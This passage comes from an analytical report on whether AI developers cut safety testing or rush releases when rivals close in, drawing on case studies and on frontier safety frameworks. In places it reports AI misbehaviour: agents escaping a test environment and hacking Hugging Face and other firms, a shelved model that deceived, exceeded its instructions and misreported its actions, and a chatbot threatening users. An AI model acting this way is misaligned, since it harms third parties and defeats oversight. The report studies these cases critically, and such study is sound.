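The comparison with Germany is weaker for today's AI companies, because their followers release products that anyone can test. DeepSeek's R1 was a real competitor, and Arbel and Tokson's own argument that knowledge leaks implies that followers will usually be close. Leaders might still overstate how much they would lose by coming second, or how unwilling their rivals would be to slow down, neither of which benchmarks can measure.

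Several leaders have also asked for rules that would apply to everyone. In July 2026, Amodei called for mandatory safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, and he and more than 1,100 other employees of leading developers asked the US government to help create tools for slowing development. A company that only wanted an excuse would have little reason to ask for a common rule, which would take the excuse away. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the companies as in a prisoner's dilemma, where each has a reason to race even though all might prefer that nobody did.

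The most common criticism of the employees' statement was that they could simply stop, according to The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026). OpenAI had just paused its own model training for a time. Its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into other companies' systems, and Altman said the incident forced the pause. Leaders can evidently stop without their rivals' agreement after a bad enough scare, although they give up much less in a short pause than in a long slowdown.

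Government restrictions that summer also showed that a company can regain the lead after a delay. Anthropic had to suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks to comply with export controls (Fortune, 2026), yet it had the top-ranked model again in November. But the government also made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6, so the episode is weak evidence of what would happen to a company that held back alone.

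### Do common rules protect the leaders?

Sceptics reply that a leader might ask for common rules because they would protect its position. If every developer had to slow down equally, the leader would keep its lead without working as hard for it. Testing requirements could also take up a larger share of a small follower's budget than of the leader's. The AI Daily Brief reports that the policy analyst Adam Thierer called it outrageous for the two leading American companies to seek limits on the whole industry, and doubted that such limits would restrain China.

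Amodei's proposals give some support to both sides. He opposed banning American businesses from using open-weight models, although a ban would have removed some of Anthropic's competition. But he wanted stricter enforcement of export controls and a crackdown on distillation, which would make it harder for Chinese followers to catch up.

The companies' motives may be mixed, as Compton's were, but a rule that protects incumbents could still make AI safer. The rule's design matters more than the motives behind it. A limit on how far the most capable models may advance would hold back the leader first and let followers narrow the gap, so an incumbent would be unlikely to want one for selfish reasons. There is much more reason to suspect self-interest when a leader asks for a limit on everyone's rate of progress, because that would preserve the current ranking.

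## What leading developers did when rivals drew close

The industry's record gives a more direct way to check whether leaders test less and release sooner when a rival gains. Timing alone is weak evidence, because leading developers now launch models so often that almost any release by one company comes within weeks of another's. Four frontier launches fell within eight days in July 2026, for example, but the dates didn't show whether any company had hurried because of the others.

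The evidence that a rival influenced a company is stronger if the company changed a dated plan after the rival's move, or if its managers named the rival as the reason for a decision, especially in private. Even this evidence covers only the behaviour it describes, so a memo in which managers tell staff to ship sooner doesn't show that anyone skipped a safety test. The sources aren't neutral either. Most reports of rushed testing come from worried employees who speak anonymously, and most accounts of restraint come from companies that want credit for it.

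### Google and Microsoft after ChatGPT

When OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, Google already had a similar chatbot model, LaMDA. Google had presented it in 2021 but let only small groups of outsiders try it, in a restricted app. Two weeks after ChatGPT's launch, CNBC reported that Google's executives had told staff the company must move more conservatively than a start-up because wrong answers would do more damage to its reputation.

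This caution didn't last. Google's management declared a "code red" over ChatGPT that month, according to The New York Times. In January 2023 the newspaper described an internal presentation with plans for more than 20 new AI products that year. Google intended to "recalibrate" how much risk it would accept, and it had set up a "green lane" to speed up reviews of whether products are fair and ethical. It announced its chatbot, Bard, on 6 February and opened it to users in the United States and Britain on 21 March.

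Bloomberg reported in April 2023 that one Google employee who tested Bard had called it a "pathological liar". It also reported that Jen Gennai, who led the company's AI governance work, had overruled reviewers on her team who thought Bard wasn't ready. Gennai replied that she had passed the reviewers' concerns to a group of senior managers, who approved a limited experiment with extra guardrails and warnings.

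Google had a stated policy of caution and dropped it within weeks of a rival's success, which is strong evidence that the rival's success brought a release forward and shortened reviews. It is less clear that users ended up less safe, because some of the earlier caution also protected Google's reputation and its search advertising.

Microsoft, which had invested in OpenAI, was far behind Google in search and had much to gain from a quick launch. It presented a chatbot version of its Bing search engine the day after Google announced Bard. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, told The Verge he wanted people to know "that we made them dance", referring to Google.

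Microsoft was already rushing to release OpenAI's models before ChatGPT came out. The newsletter Platformer obtained a recording from October 2022 in which a Microsoft executive explained to the company's ethics and society team why he was moving most of its members elsewhere. He said top managers were pressing hard to get the models to customers "at a very high speed". The New York Times later reported that Microsoft had tested an early version of GPT-4 on Bing users in India without prior approval from the safety board it shared with OpenAI. Microsoft denied this, then confirmed it. After Microsoft launched the Bing chatbot in February 2023, the chatbot threatened some users. Ten days after the launch, Microsoft limited each conversation to five exchanges.

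In the search market, the follower took risks first and the leader loosened its rules afterwards. Stafford and colleagues' model allows for this order, although the stakes here were far lower than in the arms race it describes. It is less clear who was ahead in AI itself. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, so Google was probably already behind without knowing it.

OpenAI was also worried about its rivals. The New York Times reported that the company built ChatGPT in about two weeks, partly because executives feared another company would release a chatbot before GPT-4 was ready. If so, Google hurried to respond to a product that OpenAI had itself hurried out in anticipation of a rival's release.

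OpenAI took longer over GPT-4, testing it for about six months. In its report on the model, the company discussed the danger that the launch would speed up the race. It released GPT-4 in March 2023 even though forecasters it had consulted predicted that waiting another six months and launching more quietly would reduce that danger.

### OpenAI after DeepSeek's R1

DeepSeek published R1 on 20 January 2025, and within a week its app was the most downloaded free app in Apple's US App Store. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote on X that it was invigorating to have a new competitor and that OpenAI would "pull up some releases", an unusually explicit statement that a leader was reacting to a follower.

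It is harder to find a release that OpenAI rescheduled. Its next model, o3-mini, came out on 31 January, but Altman had said in December that he expected it around then. In April OpenAI did change a published plan by deciding to release o3 separately instead of only as part of GPT-5. Altman said combining the systems had proved harder than expected, which has no obvious connection with DeepSeek.

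That same month the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut its safety testing from months to days, according to Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025). *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025) says the newspaper spoke to eight people familiar with the matter and learned that OpenAI was also devoting fewer resources to reducing risks. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* compares this with the six months that testers had for GPT-4. One current tester said the company should have been growing more cautious as models improved.

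Accounts from eight people are good evidence that OpenAI shortened its testing. OpenAI responded that automation had made its tests more efficient, which is plausible but doesn't explain why some testers felt they had too little time. METR also said it had tested o3 in a relatively short time before the model's release.

The evidence that R1 was the cause is much weaker. TechBriefly's *OpenAI rushes AI testing, raises safety concerns* (2025) singles out open-weight competitors such as DeepSeek, but City AM says OpenAI was trying to stay ahead of Google, Meta and xAI. OpenAI had also rushed tests before R1 existed. The Washington Post reported in July 2024 that the team checking OpenAI's GPT-4o model for catastrophic risks had to fit its work into one week, and that the company had invited staff to a launch party before it knew the results. OpenAI said it hadn't cut corners but acknowledged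 that the launch had been stressful.

OpenAI released GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, the day before Google's annual developer conference. According to The Wall Street Journal, OpenAI's executives wanted to launch first and draw attention away from Google. That makes GPT-4o a better example than R1 of a leader shortening its tests because of a rival, since the date of Google's conference set the deadline.

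R1 probably had more influence on the kind of model OpenAI released. Shortly after R1 appeared, Altman said that OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" in keeping its models closed, and in March 2025 he announced an open-weight model. Open-weight releases are riskier because the developer can't withdraw them. But OpenAI postponed the launch twice, and the second time, in July, Altman said the company needed to run more safety tests. The model came out in August. Competition may therefore have pushed OpenAI towards a riskier product without making it skip the testing.

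### OpenAI after Gemini 3

Google released Gemini 3 on 18 November 2025, and it outscored OpenAI's models on many benchmarks. About two weeks later, Altman declared a "code red" in a memo to staff. Google had declared its own code red three years earlier in response to OpenAI.

The projects that OpenAI delayed were commercial. Futurism's *Sweating AI Bullets* reports that Altman wanted staff to improve ChatGPT even if that delayed work on advertising and a personal assistant. According to Fortune (2025), OpenAI's chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, said the alert would help the company "focus" and improve selected areas faster, and he promised a series of releases soon.

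OpenAI released its next model, GPT-5.2, on 11 December. The Verge had reported that OpenAI moved the release up from later in the month because of Google. Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's products, said the code red had helped the model but wasn't the reason for releasing it that week. The evidence that OpenAI released it early is fairly good but disputed, and the shift would have been only one or two weeks.

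None of this shows that OpenAI cut its safety work. On 10 December, about a week after the memo, the company said it would plan as though its new models could pose a "high" cybersecurity risk. *OpenAI: Planning as Though New AI Models Can Pose 'High' Risk* (Coulton, 2025) lists several protections it was adding, including training models to respond safely to harmful requests. It was also setting up an advisory group of experienced cyber defenders. OpenAI may have hurried the product and strengthened its safeguards at the same time.

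The alarm may even have slowed some of the riskier research. Futurism cites a suggestion in The Wall Street Journal that OpenAI might have to pause its pursuit of AGI to keep ChatGPT competitive. Competition for customers can slow long-term work on more powerful systems if a company moves researchers from that work to improving a chatbot. There is little sign that any slowdown lasted, since OpenAI was describing extremely rapid progress by the following summer.

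### How followers limit withholding

Followers also affect how long a leader can usefully withhold a dangerous capability. Withholding a model prevents misuse only until someone else publishes an equivalent, and the leader loses sales for as long as it waits. The closer the follower is, the less misuse the leader prevents by giving up those sales.

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could write fluent passages of text. It published only the smallest of four versions because it worried that people would use the largest to produce fake news, spam and abuse. It released the larger versions in stages over the next nine months.

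In August 2019, before OpenAI released the largest version of GPT-2, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two young researchers from Brown University, published their own copy. They estimated that the computing cost about $50,000 and argued that withholding something so easy to copy served little purpose. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, had announced in June that he would publish a copy too, but he changed his mind after talking to people at OpenAI and elsewhere, partly because he didn't want to undermine a new habit of caution.

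OpenAI kept to its schedule despite the copies and released the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. The nine-month delay gave researchers time to study the model and work on detecting machine-written text, but copies of the full model were already available for the last three months.

Followers' releases can also change what a leader considers safe to publish. Before releasing its open-weight model in August 2025, OpenAI trained a version to be as dangerous as possible in biology and cybersecurity. It found that this version added little to what existing open-weight models, including Chinese ones, could already do, and gave this as one reason for releasing the model. This is reasonable if the comparison is accurate, but small additions from several developers can still add up to a large increase in dangerous capabilities.

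The latest case of a developer withholding a model came in April 2026, when Anthropic announced that its unreleased Claude Mythos could find and exploit security flaws that people had missed for nearly two decades. It shared the model with selected organisations through Project Glasswing so that they could repair their software first. The UK's AI Security Institute found that an early version completed expert-level cybersecurity tasks more than 70% of the time, according to *Why we have six months to regulate the AI* (2026) by CEPS, a Brussels think tank. CEPS points out that such restraint works only while nobody else builds a model that can do the same.

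Another American company, OpenAI, soon came close. On 7 August, four months after Anthropic's announcement, it disclosed in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in its upcoming Astra model. The two companies use different tests, so nobody can say exactly when OpenAI matched Mythos. But from then on, Anthropic alone could no longer keep such capabilities scarce.

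Open-weight models will matter more, because nobody can control who uses them. If they lag by six to seven months in cyber capabilities, as Epoch AI estimates, an open equivalent of Mythos would arrive in October or November 2026. It could take longer, since Mythos was unusually strong when Anthropic announced it. CEPS describes a pessimistic scenario in which such a model arrives within 18 months, and an optimistic one in which defenders use the available time to prepare.

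Leaders seem to have responded by withholding models for a new purpose, which is to strengthen other people's defences before a close follower catches up. Anthropic gave Mythos to defenders early and then, in June, released Fable 5 to the public with guardrails. OpenAI did much the same with GPT-6 Astra, which went first to customers in a programme called Daybreak (Constellation Research, *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra*, 2026). Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, described an urgent need to prepare for the same kind of development outside the company (eWeek, *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*).

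A deadline can encourage useful work, but it also favours organisations the leader already knows. CEPS notes that Amazon, Apple and Nvidia were among those with early access, while ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, spent weeks asking for it. Smaller organisations may still be unprepared when a follower publishes its own version.

### OpenAI's pause in the summer of 2026

OpenAI's conduct in the second half of 2026 is the best evidence that leaders don't always hurry when rivals are close. The order of the top developers was changing every few weeks at the time.

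In the July breach mentioned earlier, OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and four other services. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, reports that OpenAI then stopped some of its training. The company gave a fuller account in August, in OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026):

- For two weeks it paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, on its latest models intended for release.
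- It put its largest planned run of this kind on hold until it had more evidence that its safeguards worked and that the model was aligned.
- It stopped research jobs in which frontier models could run code or reach the internet, and restarted them one by one under stricter controls. Many were still waiting in mid-August.
- It expanded its monitoring, at a cost of roughly 20% of the computing power used to run the models being monitored. If staff cannot show within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity.

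OpenAI said the security work had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". A two-week delay matters when the lead changes so often, and the largest run was on hold for longer. eWeek notes that OpenAI didn't say when that run would resume.

OpenAI also slowed the release of Astra. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggests that this may have been the first time a frontier developer committed to slowing its own model because of cyber risk. According to DIGIT, Altman said the whole field would have to agree on safety standards, but that OpenAI "will act unilaterally in the meantime".

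Anthropic, OpenAI's nearest rival, didn't follow its example on pace. A week after the Astra announcement, Anthropic said its most capable models needed no pause if developers followed the safeguards in its 186-page report. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) calls this a reversal of roles, since Anthropic had usually been the more cautious company in public. Other companies seem to have followed OpenAI more readily on disclosure. DIGIT reports that OpenAI's account of the breach led them to examine themselves, and that Anthropic and Meta soon made their own disclosures.

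OpenAI had legal and commercial reasons to pause, because its models had just hacked strangers. It was also partly bound by its own *Preparedness Framework*, which requires safeguards during development once a model reaches the "Critical" level, whatever the plans for release. OpenAI acted when it couldn't rule out that Astra had reached that level, which was somewhat more cautious than waiting for proof.

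The release delay is harder to judge because OpenAI hadn't announced a launch date. It launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, less than four weeks after the warning. By then, Constellation Research thought OpenAI had fallen behind the release pace of its rivals and of open-weight developers. That pressure, if OpenAI felt it, may have helped keep the delay short.

### The cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra

The GPT-6.1 Astra case meets the standard of proof better, because OpenAI cancelled a release it had planned for October 2026. According to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra* (Gangwar, 2026), the company expected the model to be much better than GPT-6 Astra, especially at working without human help. On 28 September, after The Wall Street Journal broke the story, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release the model.

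Saachi Jain, who heads safety systems at OpenAI, said GPT-6.1 Astra "didn't quite meet the bar". *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that the model showed high levels of deception and would go beyond its instructions without checking back. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that it did worse than its predecessor in two evaluations, one on staying within its authorised task and one on reporting what it had done. Jain linked these problems to the model's greater persistence in completing tasks, a useful skill that OpenAI had to balance against unauthorised behaviour, according to *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026).

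The decision put OpenAI at a competitive disadvantage. The company gave up its October launch while Anthropic and Google were alternating in first place, and it did not release its next flagship, GPT-6.2 Astra, until November.

OpenAI probably gave up little, though. It had launched GPT-6 Astra only that month and two smaller models the week before, a pace that Gangwar calls "breakneck". It could keep selling those models while it worked on a replacement. Business customers also dislike a model that misreports its actions or exceeds its instructions, so OpenAI may have had commercial as well as safety reasons for caution. A better test would be a model that customers badly wanted but that mainly endangered other people.

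Politics may have mattered too. Beaumont notes that the news came a day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump, when companies were under pressure to answer for the misuse of their models. On the day it confirmed the cancellation, OpenAI also published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which argues that developers should have to document their safety case before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Even if OpenAI acted partly to appear responsible, it still gave up a real product.

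In November, OpenAI went further in *Managing frontier AI risk*, saying that its stricter requirements were slowing its releases. Outsiders can't check how much faster it would otherwise have moved, and a company that has lost first place may prefer this explanation to a less flattering one. But the cancelled model and the suspended training run make the claim more credible.

These cases show that a leader will accept some loss to a close competitor when the evidence of danger is strong and comes from its own systems. This fits the earlier example of a firm that runs a test only when the danger is large. Rivals may still have influenced what the leaders did. OpenAI has said that its pause hurt it competitively and argued that a developer holding back alone can lose ground, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). With weaker rivals, it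 might have paused for two months instead of two weeks.

The government restrictions described earlier also explain some of the restraint in 2026. *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Trump administration wanted to approve access to GPT-5.6 customer by customer. According to CEPS, the administration ordered Anthropic's models offline three days after Fable 5's release, citing a claimed way around the safeguards. Restrictions like these are not evidence of a company's own caution.

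### Earlier releases, shorter tests and weaker safeguards

The table separates three claims that people often run together. "Opposite" means that the company became more careful in that respect.

| Episode | Earlier release | Shorter testing or review | Weaker safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google after ChatGPT, 2022–23 | Strong evidence: internal plans and an abandoned policy of caution | Strong evidence: faster ethics reviews | Mixed: managers launched despite reviewers' objections but added guardrails |
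| Microsoft's Bing, 2022–23 | Good evidence: a recorded demand for speed | Some evidence: a trial without prior approval | Some evidence: conversation limits came only after launch |
| OpenAI's GPT-4o before Google's conference, 2024 | Good evidence: executives wanted to launch first | Strong evidence: one week for the main risk tests | No clear evidence |
| OpenAI after R1, 2025 | Altman promised it, but no release clearly moved | Good evidence of shorter tests, weak evidence that R1 caused them | No clear evidence |
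| OpenAI after Gemini 3, 2025 | Reported, but OpenAI disputes the reason | No clear evidence | Opposite: new cyber protections |
| OpenAI's pause and Astra, summer 2026 | Opposite: slower training and release | Opposite: more checks before work resumed | Opposite: stricter isolation and monitoring |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, autumn 2026 | Opposite: cancelled | No clear evidence | Opposite: OpenAI enforced its safety standard |

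The evidence in the table gets thinner from left to right. This may be because competition affects release dates more than safeguards, but outsiders can also see release dates much more easily than tests. An employee has to speak up for them to learn that a team had one week for testing instead of six, so the blank cells are weaker evidence of good conduct than they look.

The clearest cases of hurry involve companies that had just lost their lead or feared they had. Google in 2022 and OpenAI in late 2025 were reacting to a rival's better product, which put them closer to the position of a follower than that of a leader protecting a narrow lead. OpenAI's launch of GPT-4o is the best example of a company rushing its tests while still at or near the front. It supports the first view with regard to testing, but a single launch can't show that leaders usually rush tests when a rival draws close.

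## What written safety policies say about less careful rivals

Some developers explain in their frontier safety frameworks how they will respond to a careless rival. One common approach is a competitor clause, which lets a developer relax a safeguard if a rival releases a comparable system without that safeguard. Such a clause could let a follower lower the leader's standards without threatening to take the lead.

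### How OpenAI's clause works

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sorts dangerous models into two levels. A "High" model makes known kinds of severe harm much more likely, and a "Critical" one could create new kinds. High models need safeguards before release, and Critical models need them during development too. The framework covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research.

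In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause for the case where another leading developer builds or releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first "rigorously confirm" that this has happened. It may then lower the safeguards it requires, but only in the same area, so a rival's unguarded hacking model wouldn't justify weaker protection against bioweapons. It also has to meet three conditions:

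- It judges that the change "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm".
- It acknowledges publicly that it is making the change.
- It keeps its safeguards more protective than the rival's and shares information to show this.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior staff, assesses whether a model's safeguards are sufficient. The company's leadership makes the final decision, and a board committee oversees it. No one outside the company has to agree that a rival is less careful or that the total risk is unchanged.

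The third condition is meant to prevent a race to the bottom, but it sets a low floor. Suppose a rival's filters block 20% of dangerous requests and OpenAI's block 95%. OpenAI could drop to 30% and still be more protective than the rival, so how far it can weaken its safeguards depends largely on how it interprets "meaningfully". The clause drew criticism as soon as it appeared (Fortune, 2025).

Another provision has attracted less attention but may matter more. When the Safety Advisory Group decides whether a High model's safeguards are sufficient, it considers the "baseline risk from other deployments", including what is publicly known about rivals' safeguards. Because this is part of the ordinary approval process, the clause's three conditions don't apply, and a careless rival could lower the standard OpenAI applies without OpenAI invoking the clause. OpenAI used similar reasoning in August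 2025, when it defended its open-weight model partly by pointing to what existing open models could already do.

OpenAI may change or remove the clause. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) still called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks, but Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was rewriting the document by August. OpenAI has a separate framework for complying with Californian and European law, so relaxing a voluntary safeguard wouldn't necessarily change what the law requires.

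### How Anthropic reversed its starting point

Anthropic's policy has always made some allowance for rivals. In a footnote to the 2023 version, the company reserved the right to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency". Its example was a "clearly bad actor" scaling up so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, where AI could help with the defence.

The second version of Anthropic's policy, from October 2024, covered a much more ordinary situation than the first. As Williams and Freund describe it, Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent protection. In return, Anthropic would make a serious effort to persuade the US government to regulate. OpenAI's later clause is stricter in one respect, because it applies only if the rival has already built or released such a system.

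Until February 2026, Anthropic's policy started with demanding safeguards, which the company could lower if rivals were less careful. It now starts with more modest safeguards, and Anthropic will add stronger ones if its rivals do or if it has a clear lead. The policy still describes the demanding safeguards, such as security strong enough to stop government-backed hackers from stealing a model, but as recommendations for the whole industry.

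The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* that took effect in July 2026 contains two promises to delay development and release if necessary. Both apply to "highly capable" models, which could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and research engineers at a competitive cost, or roughly double the pace of AI progress.

- If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close to one, it will wait until it can argue strongly that the risk of catastrophe is contained. The promise ends when Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.
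- If Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or will soon develop one, can already make that argument, it will at least match their overall protection.

Under the first promise, Anthropic would have to wait if it had a clear lead, but not if a rival were close behind. This makes it company policy for the leader to be less careful when it has a close follower. Anthropic's three-point lead on Artificial Analysis's index in November 2026 would hardly count as significant. "Clear evidence" will also be hard to obtain, since developers don't know what their rivals have in-house.

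A single careless competitor at or near that level would release Anthropic from the second promise. The separate promise described earlier, to try to match a better safeguard of comparable cost, applies even if only one competitor is careful, but Anthropic doesn't promise to delay anything to keep it.

Anthropic can still pause in other circumstances and says it would strongly consider doing so. It clarified this in April 2026, after readers found the February wording unclear (Anthropic).

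| Policy | Starting point | What a careless rival changes | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | Pause if safeguards fall behind | Anthropic may loosen its restrictions | An extreme emergency |
| Anthropic, 2024 | Pause if safeguards fall behind | Anthropic may lower its safeguards | The rival is at or near a danger threshold, and Anthropic presses for regulation |
| OpenAI, 2025 | Sufficient safeguards before release | OpenAI may lower its safeguards in the same area | Confirmation, no meaningful rise in risk, public notice, more protection than the rival |
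| Anthropic, 2026 | A more modest set of safeguards | Anthropic need not add the stronger ones | Extra approval if rivals' risks play a major role in the decision |

Google DeepMind and Meta dealt with rivals more briefly in the frameworks they published in February 2025. Google DeepMind noted that its adoption of the measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. Meta reserved its highest risk level for models that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. A model that merely matched a rival's might not meet that definition, so a rival's release could change how Meta classified the danger even without a separate clause about rivals.

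### Why Anthropic dropped its promise to pause

Under the original policy, Anthropic committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its safeguards fell behind its models' capabilities. It dropped this commitment mainly because of competition. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that it "wouldn't actually help anyone" for the company to stop training models, Futurism reports. Semafor quotes an executive saying it made no sense to commit alone "if competitors are blazing ahead".

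Anthropic's other reasons had less to do with its rivals. It thought a single company might be unable to put the most demanding safeguards in place. The research organisation RAND had judged its highest security standard, meant to stop the most capable state hackers, "currently not possible" and said it would probably require help from national security agencies. But a company without close rivals could have waited for that help, so competition probably made this problem more urgent too.

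The old policy also gave Anthropic a reason to underestimate its models. If it admitted that a model had crossed a threshold, it might have to add very expensive safeguards or stop. Williams and Freund point out that the old competitor clause would have created a similar temptation. To continue under that clause, Anthropic would have had to argue that it was adding little to the total risk, whether or not this was true. They think it was better to drop the promise openly than to keep it and then use the exception.

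The revision left Anthropic's existing protections in place and weakened only its promises about later models. Williams and Freund were less troubled by the loss of the pause commitment, because it had always had an exception and they had doubted that Anthropic would pause. They worried more that other companies would use the revision as an excuse to weaken their own promises without adopting Anthropic's new public risk reports.

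### The critics' reply

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic broke promises that people had relied on. He agrees that Anthropic was right to say so in advance, but he thinks the change will make it harder for developers and governments to trust each other and will encourage people who want to press ahead regardless of the risk.

He also sees a large difference between the old exception and the new policy. The old exception let Anthropic lower its standard only if another developer was passing a danger threshold without proper safeguards and Anthropic's own contribution to the risk would be small. The new policy lets Anthropic cross a threshold first, even if doing so adds a lot of risk.

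Some of the anger is about what Anthropic's staff said earlier. When a critic complained that it was unclear when Anthropic would pause, Evan Hubinger replied that the conditions were "very clear". Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, recalls Anthropic employees telling him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Habryka thinks the old policy was unworkable and that Anthropic was right to abandon it, but he wants the company held to account for having made the promise.

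Sam Bowman, a researcher at Anthropic, answered that the company had misjudged how favourable the political environment would be, and that its new commitments still have some force because outsiders can check more of them. Mowshowitz expects Anthropic to go ahead with almost any model as long as stopping would be expensive. He has promised to admit he was wrong if it ever pauses for a long time at significant cost.

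Anthropic's revision is the clearest case of a leading developer lowering its written standard because of less careful rivals, though the other reasons contributed. Anthropic feared that a careful developer would pause while others pressed on without strong safeguards, and it lowered the standard because it thought this was likely. In July 2026 it wrote that this situation "has not yet arisen", so the rivals didn't have to do anything new to influence the standard.

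### When one company's safeguards achieve little

The best argument for competitor clauses is that a safeguard may be nearly useless if only one company has it. Suppose three companies sell models that could help someone attack a power grid, and only two of them use filters. Attackers will use the unfiltered model, so the filters on the other two will stop few attacks but still sometimes block security researchers with legitimate questions. If the two careful companies removed their filters, they would please their customers, and the world might be only slightly more dangerous.

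Under the marginal-risk argument, a developer counts only the danger it adds beyond what others already pose. The argument works best for misuse of models that are close substitutes. The leader's model is the most capable by definition, so a follower's model without safeguards is rarely a perfect substitute for it. Both models might count as High under OpenAI's framework even if the leader's could do far more damage.

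The argument is much weaker for accidents. If two companies each have a model that might escape human control, those are two separate dangers, and one company's carelessness doesn't make the other's model harmless. OpenAI's clause nevertheless covers AI that speeds up AI research, even though OpenAI lists loss of control as a risk of such AI.

A developer also has to decide which dangers it can't prevent. Anthropic defines marginal-risk analysis as taking account of risks "unavoidably posed by other AI systems". But two developers could each continue development because they consider the other's model unavoidable, even though either would have stopped if the other had. In Gan's model, rivals slow down somewhat when one lab holds back, so a leader that assumes its rivals won't respond will underestimate what its own restraint can achieve.

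### How small increases add up

Even if every developer honestly estimates the risk its own release adds, the total risk can keep rising, because each release becomes part of the baseline for the next. Suppose the chance of an AI-assisted disaster is 1% a year, including the risk from a careless follower's unguarded model, and developers ignore any increase of up to 0.2 percentage points. One release could raise the chance to 1.2%, and the next developer would then measure its own increase from 1.2%.

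| Release | Yearly risk before | Yearly risk after | Rise since the previous release | Rise since the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The leader weakens its filters, citing the follower | 1.0% | 1.2% | 0.2 points | 0.2 points |
| Another company weakens its filters, citing the leader | 1.2% | 1.4% | 0.2 points | 0.4 points |
| The leader releases a stronger model with the same weak filters | 1.4% | 1.6% | 0.2 points | 0.6 points |

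Every release passes the test, but the total risk has risen by 60%. If the companies had compared each release with the original 1%, only the first would have passed.

OpenAI's condition that it stay more protective than the rival prevents part of this decline. The least careful developer can never use a clause with this condition, so if every developer had one and followed it, nobody's safeguards could fall below the lowest existing level. But that level drops whenever a newcomer arrives with weaker safeguards. The condition also wouldn't stop the third release in the table, where the filters stay the same and the model gets stronger.

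A fixed baseline would work better, and OpenAI and Anthropic already use one to measure capabilities. OpenAI judges whether a model could help a novice make biological weapons by comparing it with the tools available in 2021. For its threshold on new kinds of biological and chemical weapons, Anthropic suggests comparing models with the best AI models of 2023. A rival's latest release therefore can't make a model look less capable on these measures, but it can still influence which safeguards the developer considers sufficient.

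Anthropic's policy partly addresses the problem of rising baselines. The company promises to say when it thinks a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if the model adds little to the total. Readers could then see the total rise from one report to the next, but the policy sets no level at which Anthropic would have to stop.

### Has anyone used a clause?

There is no well-known case of a developer publicly invoking a competitor clause. OpenAI mostly became stricter in 2026, with its summer pause and the cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI classified Astra as its first Critical model that September, and its *Path to Astra* described stronger safeguards for the release.

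Open-weight models could provide the first real test of these policies. Their publishers can't enforce safeguards once people have downloaded the model, so if one reached OpenAI's High level for hacking, OpenAI could easily confirm that the rival lacked comparable protection. Open models are close enough behind the leading models in cyber capabilities that this may happen soon, if it hasn't already.

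If OpenAI followed its own rules, using the clause would leave a clear record. It would have to announce the change and publish some evidence that it was still more protective than the rival. The safeguards it reported for the new model would also be weaker than those for earlier models with similar capabilities.

Anthropic no longer needs a clause to proceed, so readers can look for the marginal-risk argument in its published risk reports. If Anthropic considers the industry-wide risk high and relies partly on that argument, the report must compare Anthropic's models and safeguards with competitors', explain how the comparison affected its decision, and describe what it did to warn the public and encourage regulation. The chief executive and the official responsible for the policy normally approve these reports, but if the argument plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit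 Trust, a separate body that helps choose the board, must also approve them. Anthropic may redact the public version, but at least 200 employees see the full one.

A developer could also respond to a careless rival without leaving such a record. It could take the rival's weak safeguards into account in an ordinary release decision, as OpenAI's rules allow, or rewrite its own policy before a demanding requirement takes effect, as Anthropic did. Outsiders could detect this only by comparing successive versions of each policy with the safeguards the company reports for each model.

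## Evidence from race experiments and from other industries

The companies' record and written policies can't show what a leader would have done if its rivals had been weaker. Researchers can get closer to cause and effect by running laboratory games, where they set the rules, or by studying older industries, where many firms have faced different amounts of competition. But the people and firms in these studies are only partly like AI developers.

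### A race game with small stakes

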